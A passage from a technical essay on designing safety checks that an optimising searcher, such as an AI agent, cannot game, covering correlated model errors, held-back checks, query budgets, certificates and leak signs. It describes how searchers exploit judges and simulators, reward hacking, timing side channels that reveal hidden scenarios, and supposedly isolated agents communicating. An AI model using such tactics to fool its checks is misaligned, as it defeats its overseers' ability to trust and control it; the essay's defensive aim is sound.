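The 90 percent accuracy in that example is for ordinary candidates. A held-back model sees plans that have already passed the first model, so its accuracy on plans that exploit the first model's errors matters more. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the correlation between failures matters. Ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if their failures always coincide.

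Even a small doubt about independence changes the estimated joint failure rate. If there is a 1 percent chance that the ten safeguards always fail together, that rate is at least one in 1,000. Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* addresses this kind of doubt for software with two redundant channels, deriving bounds from an assessor's confidence that the channels do no worse than independent ones.

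The table gives illustrative figures for the plant. They assume that 25 percent of the first model's exploits depend on errors in the historical records, 35 percent on assumptions in the equations, 20 percent on failures the designers never thought of, and 20 percent on chance. They also assume that a second model that shares one of these sources passes every exploit that depends on it and 5 percent of the others. The last column assumes that half the plans reaching the final check are exploits, and that the second model passes every safe plan.

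| What the two models share | Exploits of the first model that fool the second | Chance that a plan passing both is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 5% |
| Records | 29% | 22% |
| Records and assumptions | 62% | 38% |
| Records, assumptions and designers | 81% | 45% |
| Everything | 100% | 50% |

Using separate designers does not guarantee independent failures. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

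Language models also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choices. On another, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when their companies and architectures differed, so choosing the two most accurate models is a poor way to get independent errors.

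A majority vote among models doesn't solve this problem, because it can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right. A safety gate can use such disagreement better by letting one model's objection block a plan, though it will then also reject more good plans.

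A second model's agreement with the first on ordinary cases does little to predict whether exploits of the first will also fool the second. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to score well with small judges, then scored them with a larger judge that was not used in that training. Some of the small judges had been trained on the larger judge's written reasoning, and others only on its scores. For one size of judge, the two kinds agreed with the larger judge almost equally well on ordinary answers (0.859 and 0.851, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the exploits fooled the larger judge only when the small judge had been trained on the larger judge's reasoning. The strongest of these exploits also fooled a different judge model on a separate benchmark.

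### Building the second model and measuring the overlap

A second team should therefore have its own records and equations, write its own safety specification, and not train its model to imitate the first model. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained language models to satisfy checklists for medical and scientific answers. One model judged the answers during training, and a held-back panel of three models from different companies judged them afterwards.

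With a weak training judge, the panel unanimously rejected 39 percent of newly credited medical checklist items early in training and 65 percent at the end. With a strong judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent. But the panel used the same checklists as the training judge, so it couldn't detect what they left out. Even after training with the strong judge, judges who used the checklists preferred the trained model. Judges without them preferred the original on 78.4 percent of prompts, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such errors. In the plant, two very different simulators could both approve a plan that slowly corrodes a pipe if their shared specification doesn't mention corrosion.

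The second check can also be much simpler than the first. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a complicated channel backed up by one so simple and thoroughly analysed that it may have no faults. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues explain in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that one can't estimate how often both channels fail together by multiplying their failure rates, because their failures may be related, but one can safely multiply the first channel's failure rate by the probability that the second is imperfect.

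When a searcher looks for faults in the first model, the owners should assume that this model always fails. The bound is then the probability that the simple check is imperfect. For example, the check could reject any plan that brings the pressure near the point where the relief valve opens. Like a deliberately pessimistic model, this rule would stop the hot-running plan but would also reject some good ones, and the owners would still have to justify their confidence in the rule.

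To estimate how often plans that fool the first model would also fool the second, the engineers need plans that fooled the first model and are known to be unsafe, for instance from trials or accident investigations. They run these plans through the second model and count how many pass. If they test 59 plans and the second model rejects them all, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of similar plans would fool it. The plans should come from real searches, because plans that a search has refined may be harder to catch than ordinary bad ones.

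This method can't establish very low rates. Showing that fewer than one exploit in a million fools both models would take about three million known exploits. Butler and Finelli made a similar point about software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that experiments can't justify assuming independence where failures must be extremely rare.

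If the engineers have no known exploits, they can look for signs of a shared origin. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts, since two texts with common patterns compress better together. They also measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer on ten other benchmarks. On their scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete overlap, the average was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for those with the least similar. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference. Compression may help the owners choose between candidate models, but even the most different pairs shared more errors than expected by chance.

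### What to do after a failed check

Once the searcher learns that a plan has failed, the next check is an adaptive query. With 4,600 scenarios, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of wrongly passing any one plan to 2.5 percent. If the owners reuse those scenarios until a plan passes, the limit rises to 25 percent after ten attempts and reaches 100 percent after 40, at which point it guarantees nothing.

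Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, built a system that manages this problem for teams that repeatedly update a machine-learning model. It offers three rules:

- The developers learn nothing, and the verdicts go to somebody else.
- The developers see every verdict until the agreed number of checks runs out.
- The developers see verdicts until the first pass, and then the system asks for a new test set.

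As with the plant's gate, stopping at the first pass requires no extra data, so the first and third rules need test sets of the same size. To check a model's accuracy 32 times to within one point, with 99.99 percent reliability, each of these rules needs about 63,000 labelled examples, while the second rule needs about 157,000. When a test set is used up, the system raises an alarm, and the developers can use the old examples themselves.

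The table applies these rules to the plant, with a two-point tolerance and a 5 percent chance of any wrong pass. It also shows the burden of reporting scores and of drawing new scenarios for every attempt.

| Rule for the final check | 10 attempts | 32 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, or stop at the first pass | 6,600 | 8,100 | 9,500 |
| Every verdict | 12,400 | 31,500 | 90,400 |
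| Every score, to the nearest point | 56,000 | 183,000 | 575,000 |
| New scenarios for every attempt | 66,000 | 258,000 | 950,000 |

*A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021) notes that such calculations assume a developer who is trying to overfit the hidden test set. Most developers are not, so the figures for verdicts and scores are conservative. In any case, stopping at the first pass sacrifices little and suits a plant that needs only one plan.

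Using more scenarios doesn't protect against systematic errors, and the risk from them grows with each attempt. Suppose the searcher has found no safe plan and keeps submitting different exploits, each with a 5 percent chance of fooling the held-back model. The chance that at least one gets through is 14 percent after three attempts, 40 percent after ten and 64 percent after 20. If the two models share their records, as in the second row of the earlier table, the chance reaches 64 percent after three attempts. It could be even higher if the searcher learns from each rejection.

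Replacing the held-back model after each failure prevents the searcher from learning its faults, but the chance of a wrong pass still accumulates, because each new model has its own faults and gives the next exploit another 5 percent chance. The owners do better to keep the old models and require each new plan to pass every old model as well as the new one. If the models' faults were independent and the searcher learned nothing from its failures, the total chance of a wrong pass would stay below 5.3 percent however often it tried. In practice, the searcher learns a little about each old model, and few organisations could pay for more than two or three independently designed simulators of the same plant.

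The simple check is more reliable against repeated attempts. If it has no faults, no number of attempts will get an unsafe plan past it. If the owners are 99 percent sure that it has none, the chance that it passes any unsafe plan during the whole search is at most 1 percent.

When the second model exposes a fault in the first, the engineers will want to repair it. This improves later plans, but it also makes the two models more alike. Suppose the first model has 100 equally exploitable faults and the second shares 29 of them. Once the engineers repair 40 faults that the second model exposed, 60 remain, and the second model shares 48 percent of those. The searcher will find fewer exploits, but each one is more likely to pass the final check. The owners should therefore decide in advance how many failures they will accept before they stop the search or commission another model.

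### Certifying a whole search

Checking the final plan doesn't show that the scores along the way were right. The owners may want to know that too, for example if they chose the plan because it seemed the best of 10,000. Ngo and Kim (2026), in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, show that somebody else can check an entire adaptive analysis with far less data than it takes to carry out reliably. For a search that makes no random choices, the method works like this:

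1. The searcher runs its algorithm and records the answer to every query. This list is the certificate.
2. The checker runs the same algorithm, but feeds it the recorded answers instead of querying its own model. If the algorithm produces a different final plan, the checker rejects the certificate.
3. The checker now has a complete list of the queries, and nobody chose them using its scenarios. It scores them all in one batch and rejects the certificate if any recorded answer is too far from its own.

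The last step is the fixed-list problem again, so the number of scenarios it needs grows with log k instead of √k. The proof requires the searcher's answers and the checker's scores each to be accurate to within a third of the tolerance. For 10,000 plans and a tolerance of two points, the checker needs about 145,000 scenarios. Producing answers that accurate with Gaussian noise would take over 200 million scenarios.

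The guarantee holds even if the searcher is dishonest or used bad data. If the checker accepts, every recorded answer is within the tolerance on the checker's own distribution, except with a small probability. A second team could therefore use its own simulator to check a search that relied on the first team's. But if neither simulator includes sticking valves, the certificate for the hot-running plan will pass.

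The checker saves data but not computation, because it has to repeat the search algorithm and score every query. Randomness is a bigger obstacle. Ngo and Kim use a standard cryptographic technique to extend their method to algorithms that make random choices at a few points, but the guarantee weakens exponentially as the number of those points grows. An AI agent that makes a random choice at nearly every step would be very hard to certify this way.

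Failed certificates can also be revised and resubmitted, which creates the same retry problem. Ngo and Kim therefore describe a differentially private checker, whose verdicts each reveal little about its scenarios. Ignoring constants, the checker needs log k · (1/τ² + 1/(τε)) scenarios. With ε = 0.1 and the plant's tolerance τ, privacy increases that number by about a fifth.

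## Running the query gate

The owners have to make most of their decisions about the gate before the search begins. For the plant, they could proceed as follows:

1. They write down the error they will tolerate. No passing plan may fail in more than 3 percent of conditions, and they accept a 5 percent chance that sampling error breaks this rule. They also repair every fault they already suspect in the simulator.
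2. They choose what the searcher will see. Here it sees "pass" if a plan scores 1 percent or less and "fail" otherwise.
3. They set a budget of 10,000 proposals and 20 passes, and collect the 185,000 scenarios that this requires.
4. They set aside separate scenarios for practice and for the final check.
5. The gate logs every plan with its exact score, the answer it returned, the time and the searcher's identity. The searcher can't read this log.
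6. The gate closes when either limit runs out, when the owners have a plan they like, or when something looks wrong. After that it approves nothing.
7. The owners submit their chosen plan to the held-back model, and they stop after a number of failures that they fixed in advance.
8. They retire the scenarios before another search begins.

For step 4, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests keeping 20 to 30 percent of test items for the final evaluation as a rule of thumb. The network, a group of government bodies, calls tuning on those items one of the most common and consequential mistakes. But that share is too large for the plant. It would reserve at least 40,000 of the 200,000 scenarios, and a single final check needs about 4,600.

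Software can enforce the budget and keep the log. In *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that study electricity grids, the agent sends its commands to a program that runs them, records the results and stops the agent at a turn limit. A hidden evaluator then scores the submission. The plant's owners could also encrypt the scenarios and have a separate server release the key only for queries within the budget.

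The table assumes 10,000 proposals, a two-point tolerance and a 5 percent chance of error. A different choice in step 2 would change how many scenarios the owners need.

| Mechanism | What the searcher sees | Scenarios needed | Error covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh scenarios for every plan | Every score | 161 million | Sampling error in every score |
| Gaussian noise | Every score, with noise | 24 million | Sampling error in every score |
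| Thresholdout, 20 corrections | Its own estimate or a corrected score | 1.04 billion | Sampling error in every answer |
| Ladder | Best score so far, within four points | 948,000 | Sampling error in every score the owners read |
| Noisy verdicts, 20 passes | Pass or fail | 3.2 million | Sampling error in passing plans |
| Exact verdicts, 20 passes | Pass or fail | 185,000 | Sampling error in passing plans |
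| Exact verdicts, stopping at the first pass | Pass or fail | 15,300 | Sampling error in the passing plan |
| Vote of separately seeded networks, 20 passes | Pass or fail | 300 networks | Blind spots from a training seed |
| Held-back model, one check | Nothing until the search ends | 4,600 | Sampling error, and faults the two models don't share |

Only the held-back model offers protection against a fault like the missing valve failure. The table also leaves out how much computing each method needs. Exact verdicts with 20 passes take up to 1.85 billion simulated runs, while fresh scenarios take 161 million.

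### What counts as an answer

An answer is anything that reaches the searcher and might have been different if the gate held different scenarios or a different model. If the gate rejects a plan because a valve setting is missing, the rejection message depends only on the plan and uses none of the budget. A message that the simulation crashed at minute 412 of scenario 8,113 depends on the scenarios, so the gate should return "fail" and send the details to the owners.

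Response times also carry information. *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (2024) points out that an analyst sees how long a query takes, which the usual definition of differential privacy ignores. If the gate runs a plan through the scenarios in a fixed order and stops once the plan has failed too often to pass, the stopping time can carry up to 17 bits, compared with one for the verdict. A searcher could also write a plan that pauses for an hour whenever its sensors show a particular storm, so a slow answer would reveal that the gate's scenarios include that storm. To prevent both leaks, the gate can count any run that exceeds a time limit as a failure and release all its answers at a fixed hour.

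A proof certificate can reveal even more. Dalrymple and colleagues want the verifier to produce certificates that people can audit. A proof has to state its assumptions, so a certificate for the hot-running plan might include the line "the relief valve closes when the pressure falls". An auditor could spot the fault in that line, but so could the searcher. The gate can send the certificate to the auditors and only the word "pass" to the searcher. This doesn't work if the searcher has to write the proof itself, because it needs the simulator's equations from the start.

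### The price of a counterexample

A *counterexample* is a scenario in which the plan fails. Suppose each scenario consists of readings of five conditions, such as outside temperature and feed purity, taken every ten minutes for 24 hours. That makes 720 readings, or 7,200 bits at ten bits each. Neighbouring readings are similar, so the scenario might compress to 1,800 bits. A verdict carries at most one bit, so the searcher would need at least 1,800 verdicts to learn as much as one counterexample contains. If at most 20 of the 10,000 verdicts are passes, the full set carries only about 205 bits.

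At 866 scenarios per bit, the owners would need about 1.6 million more scenarios before they could return a single counterexample. They can avoid most of this increase by removing the scenario from the gate as soon as the searcher sees it. Because the scenarios are independent, the contents of one reveal nothing about the rest. The searcher learns about the others only from which one the gate returns, and there are at most n possibilities. A counterexample therefore counts as log₂ n bits, or about 18, and requires about 15,000 more scenarios. Twenty counterexamples would raise the total from 185,000 to about 514,000.

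This saving depends on the scenarios being independent. If the gate holds 300 variations on one storm, a searcher that sees one can prepare for the rest, so the owners should remove all 300 together.

Removing scenarios doesn't hide the simulator. Engineers usually want to see the simulated run too, and its pressure readings may show the valve closing properly every time. A searcher that had never thought about the valve could notice this.

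Withholding counterexamples has drawbacks too. Suppose an honest engineer's plan fails for one of 50 possible reasons, and designing a fix for each takes a day. Trying the fixes one by one would take about five working weeks on average, while a counterexample might reveal the reason at once. Engineers who study simulated runs are also the most likely to notice that the simulated valve never sticks, but they can't notice this if the runs are withheld.

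A practice set avoids much of this delay. A plan that fails in 5 percent of conditions will fail in about 50 of 1,000 practice scenarios, and the engineer can study all 50 runs. Practice is less helpful for rare failures, since a failure that occurs once in 10,000 scenarios has about a 90 percent chance of not appearing in a set of 1,000. The practice set also shows the searcher how the simulator behaves, so the owners have to rely on the held-back model to catch the simulator's faults.

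The owners can also ration detailed feedback separately. In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026), AI agents that write game-playing programs can test them against up to 128 chosen opponents and study the replays, but they get only 16 evaluations against the full pool. The plant's gate could explain up to 20 rejections on request, each time choosing one of 32 prepared sentences. Each sentence carries five bits, so allowing all 20 explanations would require about 87,000 more scenarios.

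### Who counts as one searcher

Two searchers count as one if anything the first learned from the gate can reach the second. Suppose the owners run 100 copies of an AI agent and give each its own budget of 10,000 proposals and 20 passes. If the copies share what they learn, the owners need about 17.7 million scenarios. Giving all 100 copies a single budget of 20 passes reduces this to about 300,000 scenarios for the same million proposals.

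METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had communicated with one another. Owners should therefore pool the agents' query budgets even when they believe the agents can't communicate.

A new version of an AI system should share its predecessor's budget if its developers trained it on the old logs, gave it the old version's notes, or used the gate's answers to decide what to change. Successive agents should also share a budget when a search selects them by their scores. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) therefore also tests its agents on benchmarks not used to select them. *ClawProBench* (2026), a benchmark of workplace tasks, recommends labelling each submission by how much of the test material its developers have used. The plant's owners could similarly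 record which answers each searcher, and each engineer who instructs it, has seen.

To stop one careless team from using up the pooled budget, the owners can give four teams five passes each, as long as the total stays at 20.

### Signs that the gate is failing

The clearest warning sign is a growing gap between the gate's scores and scores on scenarios that no searcher has influenced. The US Food and Drug Administration recommends a similar comparison in its 2022 guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in medical scans. It advises companies that reuse test cases to report performance on those cases separately from performance on cases they have never used.

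With 4,600 fresh scenarios, a plan that fails in 3 percent of conditions has a standard error of about 0.25 points, so a gap of half a point could be chance, but a gap of two points almost certainly isn't. If plans from early and late in the search both do two points worse, the fresh scenarios may be harder, as Recht and colleagues found with their new images. A gap that grows during the search suggests overfitting. The comparison can't detect a fault in the simulator, because the hot-running plan scores about 1 percent on both sets.

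Passes that cluster in an odd region can point to such a fault. Suppose a tenth of all proposals run the reactor hotter than in any past record, but 14 of the first 16 passes do. If hot plans passed no more often than others, the owners would expect only one or two among the 16. The searcher may have found a fault where the simulator has little data, or it may have found a better way to run the plant. A bench test of the valve could help show which. Even if the passes don't cluster, they may include an exploit, and a single one is enough to cause an accident.

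AI reviewers can help the owners check the log. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, uses them to find cheating in its tests. The reviewers did better when given the intended solution and examples of what to flag. CAISI began with reviewers that flagged too much, which raised false alarms but made them less likely to miss a whole type of behaviour. People then refined the rules. For the plant, a reviewer could flag every passing plan that controls the pressure in an unexpected way.

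A budget that runs down unusually fast is harder to interpret. The plant's budget allows one pass per 500 proposals on average, so ten passes in the first 400 would be surprising. The searcher may be submitting near-copies of one safe plan, or it may have improved, received leaked scenarios or found an exploit. A reviewer can identify near-copies from the log, but may not be able to tell the other explanations apart. A budget that runs down slowly doesn't rule out an exploit either, because the searcher needs only one pass.

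The owners should keep these results to themselves. If they close the gate or change it because of an alarm, the searcher learns something from that too.

### Refreshing the scenarios

The FDA discourages companies from reusing test data. For those that do, it recommends drawing cases at random from a larger database that grows over time, retiring cases from outdated equipment, and setting a small, fixed limit on how often each case is used. A firewall should keep developers from seeing anything except summary results, and a log should record who used the data and what the results were. These rules suit a company that tests a few versions of a product. The plant's gate may use each scenario 10,000 times, so its owners also need a calculated budget.

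Drawing each search's scenarios from a larger pool reduces overfitting but doesn't eliminate it. If the pool holds a million scenarios and each search uses 185,000, about 18.5 percent of the scenarios in each new set will also have been in the previous one. A plan that scored two points too low on the old set would still score about 0.4 points too low on the new one, on average. The owners can avoid this overlap by never reusing a scenario, if they can collect enough new ones.

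### What to publish

Secrecy protects the scenarios, but it prevents outsiders from checking the gate. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping a test's content private but publishing its design, including what it measures and the evidence that it does so. They acknowledge two opposing views. Advocates of full openness argue that hiding any part invites bias and favours insiders, and they would deal with leaks by constantly adding new tests. Advocates of full secrecy think that openness invites gaming, and that measuring true ability matters more than letting others reproduce the result.

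Official practice mostly follows the middle course. In a programme launched in July, NIST (2026) keeps the test data sealed but publishes each model's scores, the metrics and the uncertainty. CAISI encourages evaluators to share full transcripts, because outsiders can find problems in them. For example, public logs for SWE-bench let people work out how a loophole involving the code's version history had affected the leaderboard. CAISI says evaluators can still keep a held-out test set if they share transcripts for only a representative subset of tasks.

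If the searcher can read published scores for the plant, they give it information just as answers to its queries do, so the owners should release scores and full logs only after they retire the scenarios. Before the search, they can publish the safety specification, the budget, how they drew the scenarios and a list of the simulator's assumptions. That list could help a searcher find faults, but an outside engineer who reads it may report one in time for the owners to fix it.

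The owners can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint computed from the scenarios and a secret random number. The secret number prevents anyone from using the fingerprint to test guesses about the scenarios. When the owners later release the scenarios and the number, anyone can verify that they didn't change the test during the search.
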